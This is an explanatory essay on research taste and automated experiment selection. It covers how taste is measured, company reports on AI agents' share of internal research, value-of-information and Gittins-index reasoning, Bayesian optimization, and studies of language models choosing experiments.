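# Automating the choice of the next experiment, and how its quality could be measured

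## Choosing an experiment, research taste, and who chooses now

Research taste is the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known, and what to conclude from the results afterward. Scientists use the term to describe colleagues whose projects tend to work out. AI developers now also use it to describe research agents, which are language models that use tools to propose, run and interpret experiments over many steps.

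Taste matters because researchers have more ideas than they can test. Suppose a small team has 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and thirty ideas for training a better language model, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text, raising the learning rate (how far the model's settings move at each training step), or adding more computer code to the mix. If each trial takes two hours, the team can run twenty trials, and at least ten ideas go untested. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave human experts and AI models the same limit of 40 hours on one H100.

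The shortage is worse than that, partly because ideas interact. A higher learning rate, for example, may help only once the data are clean. Thirty ideas make 435 pairs, and testing every pair would take 870 hours. Training is also partly random. The same recipe, started from different random numbers, ends at a slightly different score, so the team may have to repeat a trial before it can trust a small gain, and each repeat takes a slot from an untested idea.

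### The research loop

The team's work runs in a loop.

1. Pick a problem. The team decides to reduce the model's errors on unfamiliar text, when it could have tried to make the model cheaper to run.
2. Propose experiments. This produces the list of thirty.
3. Choose one. The team starts with the duplicate pages.
4. Run it. Someone writes the code, starts the job, fixes the crash at two in the morning and records the score.
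5. Interpret the result. Errors fell by half a percent, and the team has to decide whether the gain is real and what caused it.
6. Choose again in the light of that result, or give up on the problem and go back to the start.

Every step except the fourth calls for some taste. The first step is problem selection, the part of taste used to choose which question to work on. Experiment selection means choosing the next experiment once the problem is fixed, and it covers the third and sixth steps. It also partly includes proposing experiments, since only proposed experiments can be chosen. A selection method's search space is the set of experiments it may consider, and a poor search space limits even an excellent chooser.

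Interpreting results gets less attention, though a mistake there affects every later choice. If two identical runs of a team's model typically differ by one percent, a gain of half a percent is weak evidence of an improvement. A team that treats it as real may base its next ten trials on noise.

People often exercise one of these skills without the others. A doctoral student working on a supervisor's idea chooses the experiments but not the problem. The same split now occurs between AI agents and people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents built on Claude, the company's language model, studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

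Running an experiment well is a separate skill, usually called implementation. An engineer who doubles the speed of the training code lets the team run forty trials instead of twenty, but doesn't improve the choice of experiments. Choosing well and implementing well are easy to confuse from outside because both produce a better model at the end of the 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore let the model under test only describe experiments, while a second model, the same for every model tested, writes and runs the code.

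The boundary is less clear in ordinary work. Someone who knows the code well also knows which ideas will take an afternoon and which a month, and this affects which experiment they choose.

### What people mean by taste

Definitions differ mainly in how much of the loop they cover. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, emphasized the first step, choosing a problem, in his 1986 talk "You and Your Research". He argued that scientists who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. He counted a problem as important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel however large its payoff would be. So on Hamming's account, even choosing a problem involves judging which experiments could succeed.

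Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. They measure only the last two and acknowledge leaving out the choice of problem. Anthropic's list of what people still do better than its models has a different emphasis: picking the problems that matter, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to abandon an approach, which is easy to overlook because quitting leaves no result.

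Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result is worth interrupting the planned work to investigate and which finding a paper should put first. This matches how the work feels to the people doing it, but it groups together skills that people learn at very different speeds. A researcher may discover within a day that an experiment was badly designed, but can take months to discover that a project was badly chosen, and runs far fewer projects than experiments.

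Forecasters want a number for research taste because they can't put a feeling for interesting anomalies into an equation. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, treats taste in its AI Futures Model as something that raises the progress researchers get from a given amount of experimentation. An estimate of this effect based only on choosing experiments may not hold for choosing problems.

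Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D*. They described high-level planning, such as setting a research direction, as hard to automate. It took relatively little of their time but was crucial to whether a project produced anything. They disagreed about how formulaic the detailed planning of experiments is. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging.

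### The results nobody sees

Research taste is hard to measure because judging a choice of experiment means comparing it with the alternatives, which are usually never run. The team that began with duplicate pages learns what removing them did, but not what changing the learning rate would have done in the same two hours.

Five trials are too few to distinguish skill from luck with any confidence. Suppose six of the thirty ideas would help and the others would do nothing. A team that chooses at random picks a helpful idea a fifth of the time, and suppose a team with good taste does so half of the time. Over five trials, the team with good taste has a 50% chance of finding two or fewer helpful ideas, while the team choosing at random has about a 25% chance of finding at least two.

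More trials would fix that part of the problem, but nobody would know that only six of the thirty ideas would have helped. If fifteen would have helped, a team that succeeds half of the time is doing only as well as it would by choosing at random. Its record looks the same in both cases, because the difference lies in experiments that it did not run. If *V(a)* is the worth of the chosen experiment *a*, the skill in the choice is something like *V(a)* minus the average of *V* over the whole list. The team observes *V(a)* but has to guess the average.

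Later choices make the guess harder, because each depends on earlier results. If the team had started with the learning rate, it would have been choosing from a different list by its third trial. The score also doesn't capture all of an experiment's value. A trial that fails but rules out ten related ideas may have been the best possible use of two hours.

If it is practical to run every experiment on the list, researchers can do so and see what each choice missed. Otherwise, several people or models can work on the same problem with the same budget, and researchers can compare their choices. This comparison shows whether another participant found a better experiment, but not which available experiment was best.

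Tests of research taste can also be prospective or retrospective. In a prospective test, the chooser commits to a choice before the outcome exists. In a retrospective test, whoever sets the test already knows the outcome, but the chooser should not. Typically, a model is given two finished papers with the results removed and has to pick which one did better.

Retrospective tests cost little because the experiments have already been done, and a tester can assemble thousands of cases. But the published record is skewed, since journals mostly contain experiments that somebody thought worth running and that worked well enough to write up. A language model may also have read the results during training, in which case the test measures memory. The tester's hindsight can also bias the choice of cases. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a study that used moments when its researchers were already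 known to have taken a detour.

A prospective test avoids the leak because there are no results yet for a model to remember, but someone must pay for the experiments and wait for them. The test can also still judge choices by a poor standard. Jaffe and Sherburn point to a benchmark called TASTE, which collects judgements in advance but scores them by whether experts agree, so a model could do well by sharing the experts' mistakes. A claim about an AI system's taste therefore needs to account for both when the choice was made and what the tester compared it with.

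### Who chooses in 2026

At the leading AI companies, agents now do much of the work in the research loop, but people still appear to make most of the larger choices. The evidence for this comes mainly from the companies themselves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the clearest account of who chooses now. OpenAI says people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent makes progress, so the ratio measures activity and is little guide to who directs the research.

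OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a taxonomy from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The taxonomy divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The first category covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (word fragments) that the agents produced.

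Planning's small share of tokens is weaker evidence that agents do not plan than it seems. Abandoning a project takes one sentence, while the code for a new one may take thousands of lines, so the share would probably be small even if agents made every decision. Owen's interviewees likewise said that their own planning took little time but mattered a great deal. The rate of human intervention is more informative. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

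In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The technology outlet IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 entries. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5.

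The interpretation depends on what "led" means. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement, and Anthropic found no work at that level. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. IT之家's description of level 4 requires much less. An agent can lead a task that a person chose, and the prompt may already contain the important decision.

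The 26% measures how much of the execution Claude takes on once someone has made a request. It is an average over many kinds of task, and it doesn't measure how much of the planning Claude led, if any. Claude also produced the ratings itself, which calls for some caution about the level, though less about a rise this steep.

METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. In the public version, Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the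 redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which could have shown whether human judgement is now holding the work back.

The "RSI" in Mowshowitz's title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors, which then do the same. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. A system that writes flawless code but waits for a person to say what to try next would not qualify. Taste also affects how fast such a process could run, because each generation would have limited computing power for experiments, and poor choices would waste it.

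## What an experiment is worth before it is run

To judge a choice of experiment before the result is known, we need a measure of what the experiment is worth at that point. Statisticians developed two such measures in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still use both. Expected information gain is how much uncertainty the experiment is expected to remove, and value of information is how much it is expected to improve a later decision.

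### Removing uncertainty

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating experiments by a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon's entropy, *H*, measures how uncertain somebody is about an unknown *θ*, given the probability *p(θ)* that they assign to each possible answer:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a question with a certain answer has an entropy of zero. An experiment *e* produces a result *y*, the researcher updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the entropy changes. Nobody knows *y* in advance, so Lindley's measure averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability:

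EIG(e) = H(θ) − Σ p(y) H(θ | y)

*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) explains that this average is never negative, although a single surprising result can leave a researcher less certain than before. Information gain also equals the entropy of the result minus the entropy the result would still have if the researcher already knew the answer. An experiment with very unpredictable results therefore has no information gain if all the unpredictability is noise.

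### Improving a decision

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer took a different approach in 1961. They valued an experiment by how much better a decision-maker could expect to do by seeing the result before deciding. If *U(d, θ)* is the payoff of decision *d* when the truth is *θ*, then

VOI(e) = Σ p(y) max E[U(d, θ) | y] − max E[U(d, θ)]

Here E is an expected value, and each "max" means choosing the decision with the highest expected payoff. In the first term the decision-maker has seen *y*, and in the second they have not. The cost of the experiment is subtracted afterwards. The value of information is thus the most a rational decision-maker should pay for the data, as stated in *Optimal design of observational studies* (2016).

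Suppose the team with the H100 has a method that helped a small model and has a 30% chance of working at full scale. If the team scales it up, it gains 10 if the method works and loses 4 if it doesn't, so scaling it untested has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2. Dropping it has a value of 0, so scaling it is slightly better.

The team could first run a medium-sized pilot. The pilot detects a working method 80% of the time and a failing one 90% of the time, which leaves four possibilities:

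| | Positive pilot | Negative pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Method works | 24% | 6% |
| Method fails | 7% | 63% |

If the team scales only after a positive pilot, it gains 10 in 24% of cases and loses 4 in 7%, for an expected payoff of 2.12. After a negative pilot, the method has less than a 9% chance of working, so the team does better to drop it. The pilot raises the expected payoff from 0.2 to 2.12, so it is worth 1.92 before subtracting its cost.

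A flawless pilot would be worth 2.8, because the team would collect 10 in 30% of cases and never lose anything. This is the expected value of perfect information, which *Value of Information* (2017) describes as an upper limit on the expected gain from any new data. The team can therefore reject a pilot that costs 3 without asking how accurate it is.

In Lindley's terms, the team starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the method and expects to have 0.53 bits left after the pilot, so the pilot's expected information is about 0.35 bits. This number doesn't depend on the payoffs, but the value of information does. If the payoff from a working method were 50 instead of 10, the team should scale it even after a negative pilot, since a 9% chance of gaining 50 outweighs a 91% chance of losing 4. The pilot would then be worth nothing because its result couldn't change the decision, even though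 its expected information would still be 0.35 bits.

The two measures can also rank experiments in opposite orders. Suppose the team knows that one of its two test sets is corrupted, with even odds on which. A quick check would identify the corrupted one and yield one bit of information, nearly three times as much as the pilot. But if the team has to decide about scaling today, without using either test set, the check is worth zero because its result can't change the decision.

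Lindley meant his measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". That describes much of science, where a result may affect decisions that other people make decades later.

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo showed that Lindley's measure is a special case of Raiffa and Schlaifer's, in an argument that Huan and colleagues summarise. Bernardo treated a scientist's report of their probabilities as the decision, and the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever turns out to be true as the payoff. With that payoff, the value of information equals the expected information gain. Lindley's measure therefore suits someone who gains only by having accurate beliefs.

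The value a researcher assigns to an experiment can depend on which decisions they count. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that information becomes at least as valuable, and often more valuable, when a decision-maker takes on a further, separate decision that it could inform. A researcher who can foresee only one use for a result will therefore tend to undervalue the experiment.

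### Looking several experiments ahead

An experiment can also be useful because it improves a later one. Suppose the team now has time for only one pilot before it decides, and the corrupted test set makes every method appear to fail. If the team picks a test set blindly, it has an even chance of running a useless pilot, and its expected payoff is 1.06. If it checks the test sets first, its expected payoff is the full 2.12. The check is now worth 1.06, although it still provides no information about the method. Repeating an unchanged training run to see how much the scores vary can be useful in the same way.

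The usual procedure for a series of experiments ignores this kind of benefit. It picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, runs it, updates the probabilities and repeats. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure greedy because it ignores how each choice affects what later experiments can reveal.

The exact alternative is to plan the whole series by considering every possible first experiment, every result it could have, every possible second experiment after that result, and so on. With thirty ideas and time for twenty trials, the team would have about 8 × 10³¹ possible sequences of choices and results, even if every trial could only succeed or fail. Merging the sequences that differ only in their order still leaves over a hundred trillion situations to evaluate, and real trials have many more possible results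 because they produce scores on a continuous scale.

Rainforth and colleagues describe deep adaptive design, an approximate method that has beaten greedy methods in tests. It trains a neural network in advance on simulated experiments. The network then takes the results so far and outputs the next experiment almost instantly. But the training requires a simulator that already models reasonably well how the experiments might turn out.

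### Bandits and the Gittins index

One family of these problems, the multi-armed bandits, has an exact solution. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each pull yields a reward and information about that machine. The player wants the largest total reward, with each successive reward discounted by a further factor *β* below 1. The conflict between earning now and learning for later also arises in research. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the example of dividing one's time among favourite open problems.

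In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins proved that the player can score each machine separately and always play the one with the highest score. The score, which later researchers named the Gittins index, is the best rate of reward that the machine offers:

G = max (expected discounted reward until stopping ÷ expected discounted time until stopping)

The maximum is over all rules for when to stop playing, such as "stop after the second loss". Equivalently, the index is the steady payment per pull that the player would find as attractive as the machine. Gittins said the method reduced some previously intractable problems to calculating these indices. Weber repeats a story in which an eminent researcher, asked how they would react to news of a solution, replies that the problem is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

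The index includes a bonus for what the player might learn. Weber compares two drugs with *β* set at 0.9. The drug that doctors have tried more than twice as often has an estimated success rate a few percentage points higher. The less-tested drug still has the higher index, 0.5163 to 0.5156, so the next patient should get it.

Looking one step ahead can pick the wrong experiment even without discounting. Scully and Terenin show this in *The Gittins Index* (2025) with the Pandora's box puzzle, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. In a research version, a team has a method worth 10 and can test two others at a cost of 1 each. Method A has a 50% chance of being worth 14, and method B has a 20% chance of being worth 18. Each is worth nothing otherwise. The team can use only one method in the end.

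If the team could run only one more test, it should test A, for an expected total of 11 against 10.6 for B. Since it can run both, it should start with B. Testing B first, and A only if B fails, has an expected total of 11.4, against 11.3 for the reverse order. The team can find the right order from the Gittins index, without comparing whole plans. Here, the index of an untested method is the value the team would need to have in hand before testing that method stopped being worth the cost. The index is 12 for A and 13 for B, so B goes first. The loss from choosing the wrong order is small in this case, but it can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the puzzle.

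The proof depends on assumptions that research often violates. The player must know the probability distribution for each option at the start, advance one option at a time, and learn nothing about the others by doing so. But a trial of the learning rate can change what the team expects from a dozen other ideas. Scully and Terenin also note that the guarantee fails if new options can appear arbitrarily, as new ideas do.

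In the worked example, the team could scale its method without a pilot. When there are many methods to choose from, even this option to skip a test makes the best plan very hard to compute. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that finding the exact best plan is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. They also showed that an efficient algorithm can get as close to the best payoff as the user likes. Index scores, too, often work well outside the theorem's conditions, and Bayesian optimization relies on similar scores, called acquisition functions.

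### What someone has to supply

All of these calculations start from a list of possible experiments, prior probabilities and a scale of value. The probabilities have to cover both the unknown and the results each experiment would give under each possible answer. In the worked example, the pilot's calculated value depended mostly on these inputs. If the team had put the method's chance of success at 10% instead of 30%, the pilot would have been worth 0.44, less than a quarter as much.

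The standard calculation also assumes that the researcher will analyse the data with the same prior and model they used to plan the experiment, as *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) points out. But some of the most important results in science lead people to abandon the model.

Suppose the team forgets to stop its pilot. For two days the method shows no benefit, and on the third day the error suddenly halves. The team had considered two possibilities, that the method works at scale and that it fails, and had never given this result a probability. If its probability is zero under both, Bayes' rule divides by zero and gives no answer.

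A tiny probability can be worse, because Bayes' rule then gives an answer. Suppose the team's model gives the strange result a probability of one in a thousand if the method works and one in a hundred thousand if it fails. Bayes' rule then raises the chance that the method works from 30% to about 98%. The team would be nearly certain that the method works when it should be looking for a third explanation. Rainforth and colleagues warn of serious failures when no version of the model matches reality, particularly when each choice builds on earlier results. They suggest that simple heuristics can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

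Reserving some probability for "something else" keeps the team from becoming too confident, but it doesn't help much with choosing the next experiment, because "something else" doesn't predict any particular result. The team can use past runs to make a rough estimate of what the chance of a surprise is worth. If one in twenty exploratory runs in a new area has produced a surprise worth 40, that chance adds 2 to the value of the next such run, slightly more than the pilot was worth. The team doesn't need to know what the surprise will be, but it still has to judge which past runs resemble the one it is considering.

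### Taste as a feel for the value of information

Many people call this sort of judgement taste, and one popular account describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. An experienced researcher has seen many experiments succeed and fail, and can tell without calculating how much time a new one is worth. This would explain why taste transfers poorly between fields, since someone who has spent years training language models hasn't learned how likely a new catalyst is to work.

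The account also fits *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), which finds that the value of a sample depends on the concepts of the person collecting it. In its model, a researcher has beliefs about how the unknowns vary together, and samples are most valuable along the dimensions where prior uncertainty is greatest. Two researchers with the same data but different concepts can therefore have good reason to run different experiments.

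But the formulas rank a list of ideas that somebody has already written. They don't explain where the thirty ideas came from, or how a researcher who sees the error halve on the third day thinks of an explanation that nobody had considered. They also depend on a scale of value that has to be chosen beforehand, and deciding what is worth finding out is most of problem selection.

The word "learned" is also questionable. The experiments researchers pass over are usually never run, so researchers get only part of the feedback they would need to learn to choose well. Praise from colleagues and acceptance by journals come more reliably, so researchers may partly be learning what other researchers like.

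The description is also hard to test, because almost any choice maximises the value of information under some probabilities and payoffs. A team that skips the pilot may have bad taste, or it may believe that a working method would have a payoff of 50. An outsider can tell which only if the team writes down its probabilities and payoffs before the result arrives. The outcome alone is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. In the worked example, 23% of positive pilots lead to a failed scale-up, even though going ahead was the right decision every time.

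## Bayesian optimization: choosing when the options are listed in advance

Bayesian optimization automates experiment selection when someone can list the options beforehand and score each result with a number. The options are usually combinations of settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes in machine learning, or solvents and temperatures in chemistry. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it for experiments that take minutes or hours each, when trying every combination would take too long.

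The method is a loop:

1. Run a few starting experiments, often picked at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model to the results. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of every experiment not yet run, along with its uncertainty.
3. Score each candidate with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the prediction and its uncertainty into one number.
4. Run the candidate with the highest score.
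5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

Robot laboratories such as the mobile robotic chemist use the same loop, with a machine carrying out step 4.

### Predicting the untested options

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process. For each untested option, it gives a bell curve with a best guess *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* that shows how far off the guess could be. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, so each trial is also evidence about nearby settings.

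A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this evidence fades with distance. In one common kernel, described in *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022), the correlation between the results at two settings *x* and *x′* is

exp(−r²/2), where r² = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / lᵢ²

The sum runs over the variables, and *lᵢ* is the length scale of variable *i*, the distance over which its effect changes noticeably. The software normally estimates the length scales from the results.

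Suppose the team with the H100 expects an accuracy of about 0.70 at any learning rate, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its first trial scores 0.80. The accuracy at a learning rate one length scale away has a correlation of 0.61 with the accuracy at the rate tested. If the trial has no noise, the prediction there rises by 61% of the 0.10 difference, to 0.76, and its standard deviation falls to 0.04. Three length scales away, the correlation is only 0.01, so the prediction hardly changes.

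### A safe bet against a long shot

The best-known acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, *f\**. A candidate that falls short counts as zero, however bad it is, because the team can keep what it already has:

EI = (μ − f\*) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), where Z = (μ − f\*)/σ

Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *Z*, and φ(Z) is the height of the curve at *Z*.

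Suppose the team's best accuracy so far is 0.79, and it has time for one of two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Chance of beating 0.79 | 84% | 31% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0108 | 0.0119 |
| Upper confidence bound (κ = 2) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.0008 | 0.0091 |

Expected improvement is slightly higher for B, even though its predicted value is worse. B will probably not beat the record, but if it does, the margin will be 0.038 on average, compared with 0.013 for A.

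The upper confidence bound is simpler. It adds a bonus for uncertainty:

UCB = μ + κσ

The user chooses *κ* according to how much they want to explore. Here any value above 0.8 favours B and any lower value favours A.

Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a fixed bonus. The software draws one random set of outcomes for the candidates from the surrogate model and runs the candidate with the best outcome in that set. If the predictions for A and B are independent, it picks B about a quarter of the time.

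The knowledge gradient is the value of information when the final decision is which option to adopt. *Bayesian Optimization for Non-Convex Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2024) defines it as the expected change in the best predicted result after one more experiment. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) explains that the knowledge gradient equals expected improvement if measurements have no noise and the team may adopt only options it has tested.

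The last row of the table drops the second condition. If the team may adopt A without testing it, the team can already count on 0.80, and testing A adds almost nothing. Testing B is then worth eleven times as much as testing A. The earlier near tie depended on a rule about how the project ends, and somebody has to give the software that rule.

### Batches and cheap trials

A team with eight processors wants to run eight experiments at once. Taking the eight highest scores works badly, because they often belong to nearly identical settings around the same promising point. One remedy is to pick the best candidate, pretend that its result came out exactly as predicted, refit the surrogate model and pick again. This lowers the uncertainty around the first pick and pushes the next one elsewhere. Thompson sampling can instead make eight random draws. Experiments chosen as a batch are still somewhat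 worse than experiments chosen one at a time, because the eighth can't benefit from the results of the first seven.

Researchers can also test a training idea on a smaller model, on a fraction of the data or in a shorter run. Multi-fidelity methods combine these reduced trials with full ones. For example, the team with thirty ideas and time for only twenty full trials could run all thirty for half an hour, then continue the best ten to the full two hours. This would take 30 of its 40 hours, leaving time for five full-length repeats.

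This kind of early stopping assumes that the early ranking resembles the final one. It often doesn't for learning rates, since a high rate can lead at first and fall behind later. A more careful method uses the surrogate model to estimate how well short runs predict long ones. The knowledge gradient suits this better than expected improvement, because a half-hour run can't count as a new best two-hour result, but it can change the team's prediction of which setting will be best after two hours. The team can then choose between a short trial and a long one by comparing the knowledge gradient of each divided by its running time.

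### Against random search

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a large test of these methods, a 2020 contest in which 65 teams entered software to tune standard machine-learning models. Each entry worked without human help on 60 problems that the contestants had never seen, with 16 rounds of eight trials per problem.

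Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. On a scale where 0 is an average random guess and 100 is finding the best known result every time, random search scored 75.8 and the winner, from Huawei, scored 93.5. Random search would have needed about 15,500 trials to match what the winner achieved in 128, or 121 times as many. The ratio is this large partly because random search finds decent settings quickly and then improves very slowly, so a team that needed only a decent setting would save far fewer trials.

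All the top twenty entries used surrogate models, and the top ten all combined several methods. NVIDIA's second-place entry took half of its suggestions from each of two open-source packages. The packages scored 88.9 and 88.1 alone and 92.9 together. Combining them seems to have helped mainly on problems where one of the two got stuck.

The organisers wanted a decisive result because few researchers were using such methods. They cite a survey of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, in which at most 7% reported tuning with anything other than manual search, random search or a fixed grid.

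### Against expert chemists

Random search is a weak baseline for a method meant to replace human choices. Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, compared the method with people. They first measured the yield of one palladium-catalysed reaction under all 1,728 combinations of 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and change its behaviour), 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, so they knew how far each choice fell short of the best yield.

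Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities then played an online game. They picked five reactions at a time, up to a total of 100, and saw the real yields. The software had the same limits and started from five random reactions.

The experts' first picks were better than random, but after the fifth batch the software was ahead on average. All of its runs found the best yield, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of it. Starting the software from the players' first picks gave it an early lead but made little difference to its later progress.

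Many players stopped before using their 100 reactions, which complicates the comparison. If everyone who stopped early had reached a 100% yield in their next batch, the difference between people and software would not have been statistically significant. That assumption strongly favors the players, so the software probably did choose better, though by an uncertain margin. The players also couldn't consult books or websites, while the software was given computed descriptions of each molecule and used settings that the researchers had tuned on six other reactions.

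The three best combinations all used an unusual ligand called CgMe-PPh. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may favour ligands they know from related reactions, a bias the software did not have. But the software could find CgMe-PPh only because the researchers had put it on the list.

### Does a language model improve the choices?

A Gaussian process starts with no information about chemistry or neural networks, though such information should help in choosing experiments. When the organisers of the 2020 contest reran it with the variable names visible, some teams' entries improved greatly by starting from settings that had worked on similar problems. Language models are trained on far more information than that, so researchers have tried using them to choose experiments.

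MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, found that leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization on five single-objective reaction datasets. Bayesian optimization did better on a sixth, where the aim was to raise the yield of one product while limiting another. They recommend language models for choosing among many named ingredients on a tight budget, and Bayesian optimization for continuous variables or unfamiliar chemistry.

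A year later, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no setup matched it on average. The two studies may disagree partly because they compared the models with different statistical methods. MacKnight and colleagues used one general-purpose package, while Akke and colleagues mostly took methods that other researchers had developed for each dataset, and compared the models with whichever did best.

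Akke and colleagues also measured how much the models' chemical knowledge helped, by replacing the chemical terms with unrelated words such as car brands and trees. Knowing the chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from slight harm to a benefit of two and a half batches. On the dataset for the reaction from the chemists' game, GPT-5.4 and another model, Qwen3.5, consistently avoided CgMe-PPh, the ligand in all the best combinations. Knowledge of what usually works can lead a model to miss an exception, as it may have led the chemists to do.

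Learning from new results seems to be the harder part. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had agents search more than 18,000 genes for those that affect a particular trait of a cell, testing 128 in each of five rounds. In one version they secretly shuffled the results, so that each gene got another gene's score. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 59 relevant genes in one dataset with the true results and 58 with the shuffled ones. In another dataset it found 79 either way, so its choices evidently came from what it knew at the start.

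The newer models did respond to results, but Akke and colleagues found that they gave a few noisy measurements too much weight. They also kept choosing options close to those already listed in the prompt. This could explain why shuffling the scores made so little difference, since shuffling leaves the same options in the prompt. Exploring was mentioned in 92% of the models' written reasoning, but models without a statistical tool did not choose more unusual options when their reasoning favored exploring more strongly. When the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the model consult a surrogate model instead, it explored about as much as Thompson sampling does, but its scores did not clearly improve.

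Combining the two approaches looks more promising. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours each to tune 14 settings of a small language model, using five-minute training runs. The untuned model scored about 0.991 bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |
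| TPE (a form of Bayesian optimization) | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES (an evolutionary method) | 0.9785 |
| Language model alone, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9862 to 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |

The language models that chose alone, all versions of Qwen3.5, failed in two ways. Some ran out of memory in about half of their trials or more, even though they were given a record of which earlier trials had crashed. Another almost never crashed but stayed very close to its starting point.

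In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes every trial, and on 30% of them a language model receives the proposal and CMA-ES's internal estimates and may change the proposal. In one case Qwen3.5 replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware better, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. Giving the language model more control did not help. When Qwen3.5 made 80% of the choices, the average score was 0.9902, worse than random search. The hybrid's lead over TPE is larger than the usual variation between runs, but it is based on three runs per method on one task.

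*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) has the language model direct the search and use Bayesian optimization as a tool. On mathematical test problems with no description, the agent did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian package. When given a description of the neural network it was tuning, it had better early results than Ax and about the same final results. *LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a third design, which treats the language model's predictions as the kind of trial that uses the fewest resources. It uses them to survey the whole search space and reserves real experiments for regions where the uncertainty is high.

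So a language model seems to improve the choices, mostly early on, provided that a statistical method keeps track of the results. How much it helps varies a lot between problems.

### When the list or the score is wrong

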